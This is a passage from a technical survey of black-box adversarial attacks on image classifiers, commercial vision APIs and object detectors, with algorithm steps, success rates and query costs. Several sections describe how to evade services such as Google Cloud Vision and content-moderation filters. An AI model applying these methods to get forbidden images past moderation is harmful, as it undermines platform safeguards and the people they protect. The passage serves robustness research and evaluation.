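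*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, which searches for the signs of the gradient by repeated halving. It starts with a random list of signs and flips all of them, then each half of the list, then each quarter and so on, keeping every flip that raises the loss. If the first half of the list is right, the second half is wrong and all gradient entries are equally large, three flips are enough to correct every sign. A complete pass takes two to four queries per pixel value and, if the loss is nearly linear, does at least as well as a fast gradient sign attack with the true gradient. Most attacks succeed well before the pass is complete. RayS, from the previous section, later used the same kind of halving on targets that return only labels.

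### Square Attack

The parsimonious attack has to divide the image along a fixed grid. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, instead placed squares at random positions and kept those that lowered the margin. The L-infinity version of the attack runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colour channels by the full limit ε, choosing the sign at random.
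2. Look up the current size of the squares in a fixed schedule.
3. Place a square of that size at a random position. For each colour channel, choose a sign at random and set every value in the square to its original plus ε or minus ε, according to that sign.
4. Query the model. If the margin is lower than the lowest so far, keep the new image, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Return to step 2 until the label is wrong or the query budget runs out.

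In step 3, the algorithm adds or subtracts 2ε and then applies the limits. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the new square should be brighter. A pixel value that started at 0.40 and is now 0.35 rises by 0.10 to 0.45. Its neighbour, which started at 0.42 and is already at 0.47, would rise to 0.57, but the limit returns it to 0.47. Both values end up 0.05 above their originals. Apart from values close to 0 or 1, every value is at the edge of its permitted range, so the attack uses the whole limit from the first query. A later square can also overwrite an earlier mistake, which is impossible in SimBA because its directions never overlap.

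The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the schedule halves the area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, then four more times. The width falls to 35 pixels after 10 queries, 25 after 50, 13 after 1,000 and 3 after 8,000. Large squares can make quick progress at the start, when many changes would help. Later, a large square would probably undo some earlier gains, so smaller corrections are more likely to lower the margin.

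Squares suit convolutional networks because the first layer of such a network processes the image in small square windows. A changed area affects a window most strongly when it covers the window completely. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 different 3 by 3 windows, while a 3 by 12 rectangle, which has the same area, contains only 10. Thirty-six scattered pixels usually contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that squares contain the most windows for their area, and tested each choice in the design on a ResNet-50:

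| Pixels changed | Signs | Starting image | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Square | One per value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Every version succeeded on all the images. Most of the reduction in queries came from grouping pixels and giving those in each group the same sign, while replacing rectangles with squares helped less. Stripes more than halved the median number of queries, since convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to such patterns.

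The researchers also compared untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. They took the figures for the parsimonious attack from Moon and colleagues, who had not tested it on a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Inception v3: failures | Mean | Median | ResNet-50: failures | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 3.4% | 957 | 218 | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
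| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 237 | – | – | – |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |

On VGG-16, an older network, Square Attack never failed and needed a median of one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

These low query counts depend on a generous limit. A change of 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255, while Uesato and colleagues allowed only 2 when they tested a defence on ImageNet. When Moon and colleagues reduced the limit from 0.05 to 0.01, their attack's success rate on Inception v3 fell from 98.5% to 81.3%, and its mean query count tripled to 2,141. Square Attack would probably need more queries too.

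Under an L2 limit, the attacker can't change each pixel value independently, because a larger change in one place leaves less for the others. The L2 version of Square Attack picks two squares, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed allowance to strengthen the perturbation in the other. With a limit of 5, it failed on 0.7% of images on the ResNet-50, compared with 6.8% for the bandit attack and 12.7% for SimBA-DCT. On Inception v3, SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5%. Guo and colleagues had found SimBA-DCT more reliable than the bandit attack, but they hadn't fixed a distance limit in advance, which helps explain why it was less reliable here.

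### A check for gradient masking

Square Attack can also expose gradient masking, because it does not rely on gradients. Its proposals change pixel values by up to 2ε, which can be enough to cross a plateau where smaller steps would leave the scores unchanged. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on digit classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity attacks. When the perturbation was instead given an L2 limit of 2.5, projected gradient descent with 100 restarts left 36.0% of the digits correctly classified, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%.

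Square Attack also worked against clean logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to give similar logits to different images. The network's accuracy on digits was 62.4% under one run of projected gradient descent, but 6.1% under Square Attack. Projected gradient descent reached 4.1% only with 10,000 restarts.

The attacks' results are much closer when the gradients are informative. On Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, with its intended L-infinity limit of 0.3, the best attack with full access to the model reduced accuracy to 88.13%, and Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%. Square Attack took 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries for each image, which is practical for a researcher testing their own model but not for most outside attackers.

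Croce and Hein therefore included Square Attack in AutoAttack, a test suite that they presented in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). The suite contains four attacks:

- two versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes and use different losses
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the closest adversarial example
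- Square Attack, the only one that doesn't use gradients

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. If the gradient-based attacks leave 60 of 100 images correctly classified and Square Attack leaves 10, the classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack is at most 10%, and the gap suggests gradient masking. Even attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images, so the combination is stronger than any one of them. Croce and Hein also fixed all the attacks' settings in advance, which prevents the developers of a defence from accidentally testing it with a badly tuned attack.

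AutoAttack soon became a standard test. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench ranked more than 120 defended models and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Researchers still use the suite. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies it to 1,024 images per model. But passing it doesn't prove that a model is robust, because Square Attack relies on scores that respond to its squares, and a defence that disturbs the scores can weaken it too.

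### Surrogates as guides

A surrogate model is another source of prior knowledge. The attacker can use it to choose queries, and use the target's answers to correct the surrogate's mistakes.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, did this for targets that return scores. Their attack, P-RGF, computes the surrogate's gradient at the current image and scales it to length 1. Call the result v. The attack then tilts its random directions towards v:

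u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w,

where w is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the attacker trusts the surrogate. The attacker measures the slope of the target's loss along each u with finite differences and averages the results, as in NES.

The best λ depends on α, the cosine between v and the target's true gradient. The attacker can estimate α from a few queries by dividing the slope along v by the length of the true gradient. To estimate that length, the attacker measures the slopes along ten random directions, averages their squares, multiplies the average by the number of pixel values and takes the square root.

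A surrogate's gradient can be useful even when it is only weakly aligned with the target's. With 50 random directions per estimate on Inception v3, Cheng and colleagues' formula sets λ to 1 once α, the cosine between the two gradients, exceeds about 0.019. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradient directly and skips the 50 queries, which would have produced an estimate with a cosine of about 0.014 to the target's gradient. If α is below about 0.002, the surrogate is no better than a random direction, and the formula sets λ to 0.

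The researchers used ResNet-152 as the surrogate in untargeted attacks on three other networks, with a budget of 10,000 queries. The success rate was at least 97.7% both with and without the surrogate, so the mean query counts can be compared.

| Target | Random directions only | With surrogate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 43% |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 61% |

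The saving was largest on ResNet-50, whose design is closest to the surrogate's. When the attack also used tiles, the surrogate saved only 29% to 46% of the queries, probably because the two kinds of prior knowledge overlap. The L2 limit on Inception v3 was about 16, over three times the limit in Andriushchenko and colleagues' test, so these counts are of little use for comparing P-RGF with Square Attack.

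*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) had already used a surrogate against targets that return only labels. Its Biased Boundary Attack makes three changes to how the Boundary Attack chooses its sideways steps. It draws them from Perlin noise, a low-frequency pattern from computer graphics. It alters the image more where it differs most from the original, since alterations elsewhere would need undoing later. It also mixes each step with the surrogate's gradient.

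They tested the changes in targeted attacks on Inception v3, with 15,000 queries for each of 1,000 images.

| Changes to the Boundary Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Surrogate only | 38% |
| Regions of difference only | 44% |
| Low frequencies only | 57% |
| Low frequencies and regions | 80% |
| All three | 85% |

The surrogate was weak, and projected gradient descent on it fooled the target in only 9% of cases. It still helped a little by the end, although at 10,000 queries the attack with all three changes was slightly behind the one without the surrogate (69% compared with 72%). In a competition against defended networks with only 1,000 queries per image, Brunner and colleagues used two surrogates, one adversarially trained. Low-frequency steps reduced the median L2 distance from 20.2 to 15.1, and the surrogates reduced it to 9.5. The surrogates may have helped more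 here because they were better, but the images were also smaller and the query budget tighter.

QEBA, which Huichen Li and colleagues published in 2020, makes a similar change to HopSkipJump. It draws its random steps from a much smaller set of directions, which can come from coarse grids, low frequencies or the main patterns in a surrogate's gradients. TREMBA and BASES also use surrogates to narrow the search, and researchers tried both on Google Cloud Vision.

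Park and colleagues (2024) combined a pretrained surrogate with label-only queries for attackers who can send very few queries. At budgets of 100 and 250 queries, they reported about five times the success rate of the attacks they compared it with. A fivefold increase can still leave the success rate low, for example if it rises from 4% to 20%. But HopSkipJump needs many times more queries to find a good perturbation on ImageNet, so even a modest success rate would matter to an attacker whose target limits queries.

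If the surrogate is unlike the target, the attacker loses some or all of this saving. The effect depends on how strongly the attack relies on the surrogate. P-RGF can measure the mismatch and return to nearly random directions, though each check takes a few queries. When Cheng and colleagues fixed λ at 0.5 instead, the success rate on Inception v3 fell to 96.5%, slightly below the 97.7% they had achieved without a surrogate. The Biased Boundary Attack still tries directions away from the surrogate's gradient, so a misleading surrogate slows it down but doesn't stop it. An attack that searches only among directions taken from the surrogate fails if none of them leads to an adversarial example.

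A surrogate can also become less useful during an attack. Cheng and colleagues found that its gradient was most similar to the target's at the start and became less similar as the attack went on. Their surrogate and targets were all trained on the same ImageNet photographs and classes, which makes similar gradients more likely. An attacker facing a commercial service can't count on that overlap in training data.

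## 2017 to 2026: attacks on Google Cloud Vision and other commercial services

Google Cloud Vision returns labels for any picture a customer uploads. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had attacked digit classifiers trained on data they supplied themselves. Google trained Cloud Vision on its own pictures, so an outside attacker knows neither its design nor its training data. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) changed the service's labels by adding only random noise to pictures.

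The attack used impulse noise, which sets a random share of the pixel values to 0 or 255. The share started at 5% and rose in steps of 5 percentage points until the service returned completely different labels. On 100 ImageNet pictures this took an average of 14.25% noise, or about three noisy images per picture, and 35% was always enough. The service labeled a teapot "Biology" at 10% noise and an airplane "Bird" at 20%. Preventing it from detecting faces took more noise, an average of 23.8% over 40 photographs.

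People can easily see this noise but can still recognise the objects. If each colour value changes independently, changing 14.25% of them affects about 37% of the pixels. In a 224 by 224 image, the L2 distance would be at least 73, while SimBA's perturbations on a ResNet-50 averaged about 4. The result therefore provides little evidence about small perturbations, but it matters for a service that filters forbidden pictures, because a noisy picture may get past the filter and still be recognisable to people.

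A noise filter that replaces corrupted values with a weighted average of their neighbours undid most of the damage. It works because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. With 10% noise, a picture of a gazelle received the labels "Ecosystem", "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower". After filtering, the service again returned "Mammal" and "Gazelle", with their original scores of 92% and 91%. Hosseini and colleagues tested the filter only on random noise, not on perturbations designed to survive it. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that the service had since become more robust to perturbations, but that rotating a picture could still change its labels.

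### A targeted attack with partial information

A targeted attack on the same service is much harder, and Ilyas and colleagues named three reasons. Google doesn't publish the full list of labels, so the attacker has to find a target label by uploading pictures. Each answer contains a varying number of labels, up to about ten, and the attacker can't see the target's score when the target isn't among them. The scores are also not probabilities. Several can be close to 100% at once, so raising the score of "dog" doesn't necessarily lower the score of "skiing".

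A photograph of skiers receives no score for "dog", so the partial-information algorithm starts from a photograph of a dog and turns it into the skiers:

1. Take a picture that already receives the target label. Move every pixel value that differs from the original photograph's by more than 0.5 to the edge of that limit.
2. Estimate with NES, from 50 queries, how to change the image to raise the target label's score.
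3. Take a step in that direction, and apply the current distance limit again.
4. Query the result. If the target label is still in the list, keep the image and lower the limit by 0.001. If the label has disappeared, try smaller steps. If those fail too, go back to the previous image, relax the limit slightly and tighten it more slowly from then on.
5. Return to step 2 until the limit has reached its final value and the target label is at the top.

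Suppose a pixel value is 0.80 in the photograph of the skiers and 0.10 in the photograph of the dog. Ignoring the steps that raise the score, a limit of 0.5 sets the pixel to 0.30, a limit of 0.25 sets it to 0.55, and a limit of 0.05 sets it to 0.75. Each reduction removes some of the dog and tends to lower the "dog" score, which the NES steps then raise again. Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack works the same way but has to estimate the missing score from noisy copies of the image.

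On Inception v3, the algorithm succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries. Many of those queries result from the slow tightening. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 reductions, and 450 gradient estimates take 22,500 queries even if every step succeeds. In an earlier version, where the attacker saw the ten highest scores instead of only the top one, the success rate was 95.5% and the mean was 104,342 queries.

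Ilyas and colleagues then made Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, twice the limit in the ImageNet test. "Snow" still scored 84% and "Arctic" 70%, so the attack added a false label without removing all the true ones. They demonstrated this on only one photograph and gave no success rate or query count for the service. The 93.6% figure is for Inception v3.

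### Lowering the scores of the true labels

An untargeted attack doesn't need the hidden score, because the true labels are in the list from the start. In the earlier version of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues attacked a picture of a rifle by lowering the highest score among all labels that meant roughly "gun". They included all these labels because switching between similar labels, such as from "tabby cat" to "Persian cat", would hardly count as an error.

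In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (2018), Bhagoji, He, Li and Song also used gradients estimated from scores, to attack a content-moderation model hosted by Clarifai. Moderation is a more natural target than general labelling because people who upload forbidden pictures have a reason to evade it.

Guo and colleagues tested SimBA, their random search along fixed directions, against Google Cloud Vision on 50 random pictures. The goal was to remove the three labels that originally ranked highest, by lowering the largest of their remaining scores at each step. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the pictures within 5,000 queries. A low-frequency version of the Boundary Attack succeeded on about 25% with the same budget, but it used only the labels, not their scores.

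In the published example, the service gave an unchanged picture of camera equipment 61% for "Gun" and 53% for "Weapon". The attack strengthened this mistake, raising both labels to the top with 94% each and removing the labels "Camera Accessory", "Product" and "Hardware".

### TREMBA: searching a generator's code

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, cut the number of queries much further with surrogates. Their attack, TREMBA, first trains a generator, a network that produces perturbations. An encoder compresses the image x into a short list of numbers z, called its code, and a decoder D turns the code into a perturbation,

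δ = ε · tanh(D(z)).

The function tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, so no pixel value can change by more than ε. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the perturbations fool the surrogates, four public ImageNet networks. This takes many images and a lot of computation, but no queries to the target.

The attacker then leaves the generator unchanged and runs NES on the code. For each query, the attacker decodes a slightly altered code, adds the resulting perturbation to the image and reads the target's answer. In a later comparison, the code had 1,568 numbers, about one for every hundred pixel values. The smaller space is only part of the explanation, since AutoZOOM also searches a compressed space, but with an autoencoder that learned to rebuild ordinary images. TREMBA's generator learned to produce perturbations that fool networks. Perturbations aimed at "tench",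 a kind of fish, contained patterns like fish scales.

The results below are for a 19-layer ImageNet network, with "tench" as the target and an L-infinity limit of about 0.03. The means include a penalty for failing on images where another attack succeeded.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM | 25.8% | 40,195 |
| NES | 94.9% | 12,283 |
| P-RGF | 96.1% | 6,951 |
| TREMBA | 98.5% | 853 |

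A targeted attack needs a separate generator for each target class, so the method suits an attacker who wants to give many images the same false label.

Huang and Zhang ran untargeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and at most 500 queries per picture. TREMBA changed the top label of nine out of ten pictures with an average of 8 queries, while NES changed seven with an average of 245. With only ten pictures, TREMBA's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

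### BASES: adjusting the weights of surrogates

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, reduced the search to 20 numbers. As Liu and colleagues had done in their transfer attack on Clarifai, they attack several surrogates at once. Liu and colleagues fixed the surrogates' weights in advance, whereas the new attack, BASES, adjusts them to the target's answers. It looks for an image x′ that minimises

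w₁L₁(x′) + w₂L₂(x′) + … + w₂₀L₂₀(x′),

where Lᵢ is the margin on surrogate i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The attacker solves this problem by projected gradient descent on their own computer and sends only the finished image to the target. If the image fails, the attacker picks one surrogate, makes one image with a higher weight for it and another with a lower weight, queries both and keeps the better weights.

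Suppose an attacker uses two surrogates, the first of which resembles the target more. With weights of 0.5 each, the first image leaves the target's margin at 0.20, so the attack fails. Raising the first weight by 0.25 and rescaling both gives 0.60 and 0.40, while lowering it gives 0.33 and 0.67. These pairs produce margins of 0.05 and 0.30, so the attacker keeps the first pair. The attacker then changes the second weight. Lowering it gives 0.80 and 0.20 and a margin of −0.03, so the attack succeeds after five queries, although each image differs from the previous one in thousands of pixel values.

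In targeted attacks on three ImageNet networks, BASES succeeded on at least 95.9% of 1,000 images, averaging 3 queries or fewer. Much of this success came from transfer. On the 19-layer network, the first query, which weighted the surrogates equally, succeeded on 54% of images, and later queries raised this to 96%. The 20 surrogates were also trained on ImageNet and included close relatives of all three targets. In a separate test, the researchers prepared a sequence of images against one network and tried them on others that returned only labels. The attack worked on nearly all of these networks, but a large vision transformer, whose design differs from that of most of the surrogates, gave the chosen label on only 63% of images.

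Google Cloud Vision is a better test because its training data and labels differ from the surrogates'. With a perturbation limit of about 0.047, BASES changed the top label of 91 of 100 pictures, using an average of 2.9 queries. At this sample size, the true rate is probably between 84% and 96%.

### Changing the top label and choosing it

On Google Cloud Vision, TREMBA and BASES counted any change in the top label as a success. Changing the label is easier than producing a chosen one, as it is in transfer attacks, because the perturbation only has to move the image out of the true label's region.

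The service's overlapping labels make the task easier still. It gave the unaltered gazelle "Mammal" with 92%, "Gazelle" with 91% and "Vertebrate" with 90%. If a perturbation lowered the first score by two points, "Gazelle" would move to the top, and the attack would count as a success although every label was still correct. Huang and Zhang and Cai and colleagues don't report how many of their successes were of this kind. The tests on Google Cloud Vision therefore measure different things:

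| Attack | What counted as success | Pictures | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Completely different labels | 100 | 100% with up to 35% noise | About 3 on average |
| Partial information | "Dog" as the top label | 1 | – | Not reported |
| SimBA | Original top three labels gone | 50 | About 70% | At most 5,000 |
| TREMBA | Any other top label | 10 | 90% | 8 on average |
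| BASES | Any other top label | 100 | 91% | 2.9 on average |

SimBA had to remove three labels, a stricter goal than that of BASES, so its lower success rate doesn't make it the weaker attack. Random noise met the strictest untargeted condition in the table with very few queries, but only by changing the pictures far more than the other attacks did.

### What the queries cost

The table uses Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries and the Google price of $1.50 that Guo and colleagues report. It ignores any free queries. The last three rows use Ilyas and colleagues' medians for targeted attacks on Inception v3.

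| Attack | Queries per picture | At Clarifai's price | At Google's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 2.9 | Under 1 cent | Under 1 cent |
| TREMBA | 8 | 2 cents | About 1 cent |
| SimBA, full budget | 5,000 | $12 | $7.50 |
| NES, all scores | 11,550 | $28 | $17 |
| NES, top label and score | 49,624 | $119 | $74 |
| NES, labels only | 2.7 million | $6,480 | $4,050 |

The label-only attack is the only one expensive enough to deter someone with a single valuable picture. Time may be a greater obstacle than money. At one query per second, 11,550 queries take a little over three hours, 49,624 take nearly 14 hours and 2.7 million take 31 days. Services can also limit each customer's query rate. Thousands of nearly identical uploads from one account are also more conspicuous than three, which look like ordinary use.

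Attacks that use surrogate models do part of the computation on the attacker's own computer. With 20 surrogates, BASES took about 18 seconds on a graphics card to prepare each query. This is slower per query than NES, but the time is negligible when the attack needs only three queries.

### Transfer without feedback

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues tested pure transfer attacks on Google Cloud Vision and the vision services of Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined surrogate models, training methods and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings. For each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification, they made 36,000 adversarial images from 200 photographs.

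For images of objects, they listed by hand which of each service's labels were acceptable for each of ten ImageNet classes. They ignored labels below a minimum score, 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two, and counted an image as misclassified only if no acceptable label remained. This is fairer than checking only the top label. Amazon's service, for example, gave an unaltered picture of a baseball 91.7% for "Sports", 86.7% for "Sphere" and 78.9% for "Baseball".

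| Service | Misclassified | Received the surrogate's wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These averages cover all the settings that use residual networks as surrogates, so they describe an attacker who picks one of those settings at random. They may include pictures that the services would have misclassified anyway. Mao and colleagues discourage readers from using the averages to rank the services, because the ten classes and the hand-made lists affect the results.

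The last column can exceed the one before it because a service can return the wrong label alongside a correct one, as Google did with the skiers. Mao and colleagues present the last column as evidence that targeted attacks transfer, contrary to Liu and colleagues' finding that they almost never do. But Mao and colleagues' test is easier than a true targeted attack, in which the attacker has to choose the label in advance. They took as the target whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, even when the attack algorithm had been free to reach any label.

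Only some of the rules from laboratory tests held. Attacks that took a single gradient step transferred better than those that took many small ones, probably because the multi-step attacks fit the surrogate too closely. The fast gradient sign method was among the best, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation, was among the worst. No surrogate design was best in every case, and simpler surrogates were not reliably better than deeper ones. A perturbation's L2 norm predicted its success better than its L-infinity norm did.

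BASES reached 91%, higher than these averages, because Cai and colleagues used 20 surrogates instead of one, corrected failures with queries and counted any new top label as a success. The two results are compatible, and Mao and colleagues' figures better indicate what a careless attacker would achieve.

### Simpler ways to evade a service

None of these experiments shows that criminals attack vision services this way. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), a paper on the gap between research and practice, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues doubt that they do. They could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients to evade a model, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies their argument to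 network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders can't normally query. The most practical attacks on these systems are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model.

The argument is weaker for vision services in one respect, because their owners sell queries to anyone with an account. It also applies more to TREMBA, BASES and NES than to SimBA and random noise. TREMBA and BASES compute gradients on surrogates and NES estimates them, while the other two do neither. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar point about malware, where an attacker could replace the gradient with random changes and keep the best candidate, leaving the rest of the attack much the same.

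The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed and a company that discovers one may not publish it. A stronger reason to expect simpler methods is that real attackers don't have to keep their changes within the researchers' distance limits. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) considers it unclear how the usual definition of robustness applies to deployed vision models, and notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can visibly alter it as long as it remains useful to its viewers. Visible noise or a rotation may be enough, and the attacker can try either with a few uploads.

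## 2019 to 2026: attacks on object detectors

A classifier gives one set of scores for a whole picture, while an object detector returns a list, possibly empty, with one entry for each object it finds. Each entry contains a label, a confidence score and the position of a bounding box, the rectangle around the object. An attacker therefore receives more numbers per query than from most classifiers, but usually has more outputs to change.

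### Boxes and overlap

Most detectors score many candidate boxes, many of which cover the same object. They remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, deletes any others with the same label that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining candidates. They also drop candidates whose confidence is below a threshold. The attacker receives only the boxes that are left.

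The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two boxes each measure 10 by 10 units, and one lies 5 units to the right of the other. They share 50 square units and together cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33. A detection usually needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, so a box that far from the true position would count as wrong even with the right label. A sideways shift of about 3.3 units lowers the IoU of these boxes to 0.5.

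### Mean average precision

Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy by its mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. To calculate the average precision for one class, researchers rank the boxes with that label by confidence, calculate precision and recall at each rank, and average the precision over the levels of recall. The mAP is the mean over all classes. For COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 object classes, mAP is also averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

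For example, suppose a set of pictures contains two dogs. The detector reports a correct box with confidence 0.9, a false one with 0.8 and another correct one with 0.7. The precision is 1 when the first dog is found and 2/3 when the second is, so the average precision is 0.83. An attack that removes the second correct box lowers it to 0.5. An attack that adds a false box with confidence 0.95 also lowers it to 0.5, because the precision is then 1/2 when each dog is found. A false box with confidence 0.6 wouldn't change the average precision, because it ranks below both correct boxes. A fall in mAP therefore doesn't show what kind of mistake an attack caused, and some mistakes don't lower it at all.

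### Three goals

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) distinguishes three attack goals. An object-vanishing attack makes the detector miss objects, an object-fabrication attack makes it report objects that aren't there, and a mislabeling attack changes the labels but keeps the bounding boxes. The paper's attacks use gradients, but query attacks can have the same goals.

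Making an object vanish from a detector's output is hard partly because the detector may replace a suppressed box with another. Suppose two candidate boxes cover the same dog with confidences of 0.90 and 0.85, and the detector reports only the first. If a perturbation lowers the first to 0.60 and leaves the second unchanged, the detector reports the second instead. The attacker sees a drop of only 0.05, although the first box's confidence fell by 0.30. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) named this replacement as one of two main obstacles in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*. The other is the number of possible boxes, which grows with the square of the number of pixels because two corners define a box.

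Boxes that suddenly appear or disappear also disrupt gradient estimates. If the detector reports a box with confidence 0.30 for one image in an NES pair and no box for the other, and σ is 0.001, counting the missing box as zero gives a finite-difference slope of 0.30/0.002, or 150. This number mostly reflects the reporting threshold, not how quickly the confidence was changing. Once a box disappears, the attacker also can't tell whether its confidence is just below the threshold or close to zero.

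### Hiding objects with evolutionary search

*An adversarial attack on DNN-based black-box object detectors* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) presented the Evaporate Attack, which uses only the positions and labels of the reported boxes. This makes it a decision-based attack, although box positions, unlike class labels, can change gradually. By the strict test of hiding every object, it succeeded in 84% of cases on YOLOv3, which predicts boxes and labels in a single pass, and in 48% on Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them.

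Lyu, Tan and Xue (2021), in *A CMA-ES-Based Adversarial Attack Against Black-Box Object Detectors*, used covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), an evolution strategy related to NES. CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution, moves its centre towards the best ones and changes its shape to favour directions that have produced better candidates. The shape is stored as a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of values varies together, so 3,072 pixel values need about 9.4 million entries. Lyu and colleagues therefore reduced the number of values to search and perturbed only the area inside an object's bounding box.

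Their attack hid one chosen object in 86% of cases, using 5,124 queries on average. It hid all objects in 74% of cases, using 6,154 queries on average.

### Parallel Rectangle Flip

The Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA), first presented in 2021, adapts Square Attack's random search to detectors. Liang and colleagues called it the first query attack on object detection, but the Evaporate Attack had appeared a year earlier. PRFA reads the reported boxes and the confidence of each box's top label. It works as follows:

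1. Query the original image and use the reported boxes to choose the area to search.
2. Pick up to four random positions in that area and place a square of perturbation at each. The squares start at about 5% of the image's area and shrink according to a fixed schedule.
3. Reverse the sign of the perturbation in half of each square, either side by side or top and bottom.
4. Query the image and keep the changes only if the objective improves.
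5. Return to step 2, using fewer positions as the attack goes on.

The objective compares reported boxes with true boxes of the same class. While a box's confidence is at least 0.90, the attack tries to reduce the box's overlap with the true box. Below 0.90, it tries to reduce the gap between the label's score and the highest score among the other classes. If a detector returns only the top label's score, an attacker can't compute this gap and would have to lower the top score instead.

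Step 3 gives the two halves of a square opposite signs, whereas Square Attack gives each colour the same sign throughout a square. An attack on a classifier only has to change its overall answer, but a detector has to treat a region as one object. Opposite perturbations in the two halves may make it split the region into separate boxes, neither of which fits the object. On Faster R-CNN, a search with plain squares lowered the mAP to 0.28. Restricting the search to the reported boxes gave 0.26, and adding the sign reversals gave 0.24. Using several squares at once without reversals gave 0.22, and the full attack gave 0.21. Most of the improvement over the restricted search therefore came from using several squares at once.

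The main comparison covered 100 COCO images, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and about 4,000 queries per image. It included Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, as well as ATSS and FCOS, which select their candidate boxes differently. The table gives mAP, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | ATSS | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| NES | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
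| SignHunter | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Square Attack | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| PRFA | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

PRFA was clearly better than Square Attack only on Faster R-CNN. Its advantage on YOLOv3 and ATSS was small for a test of 100 images, and it did slightly worse on FCOS. NES barely affected any of the detectors. The query limit alone probably doesn't explain this, because NES succeeded on most images in untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with an average of 1,735 queries.

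PRFA averaged between 2,949 and 3,500 queries, so many of its runs must have used most or all of the budget. Under the same L-infinity limit, Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries to change a ResNet-50 classifier's label. The attacks have different goals, but the gap gives some idea of how much harder it is to disrupt a detector's whole list of boxes than to change one label.

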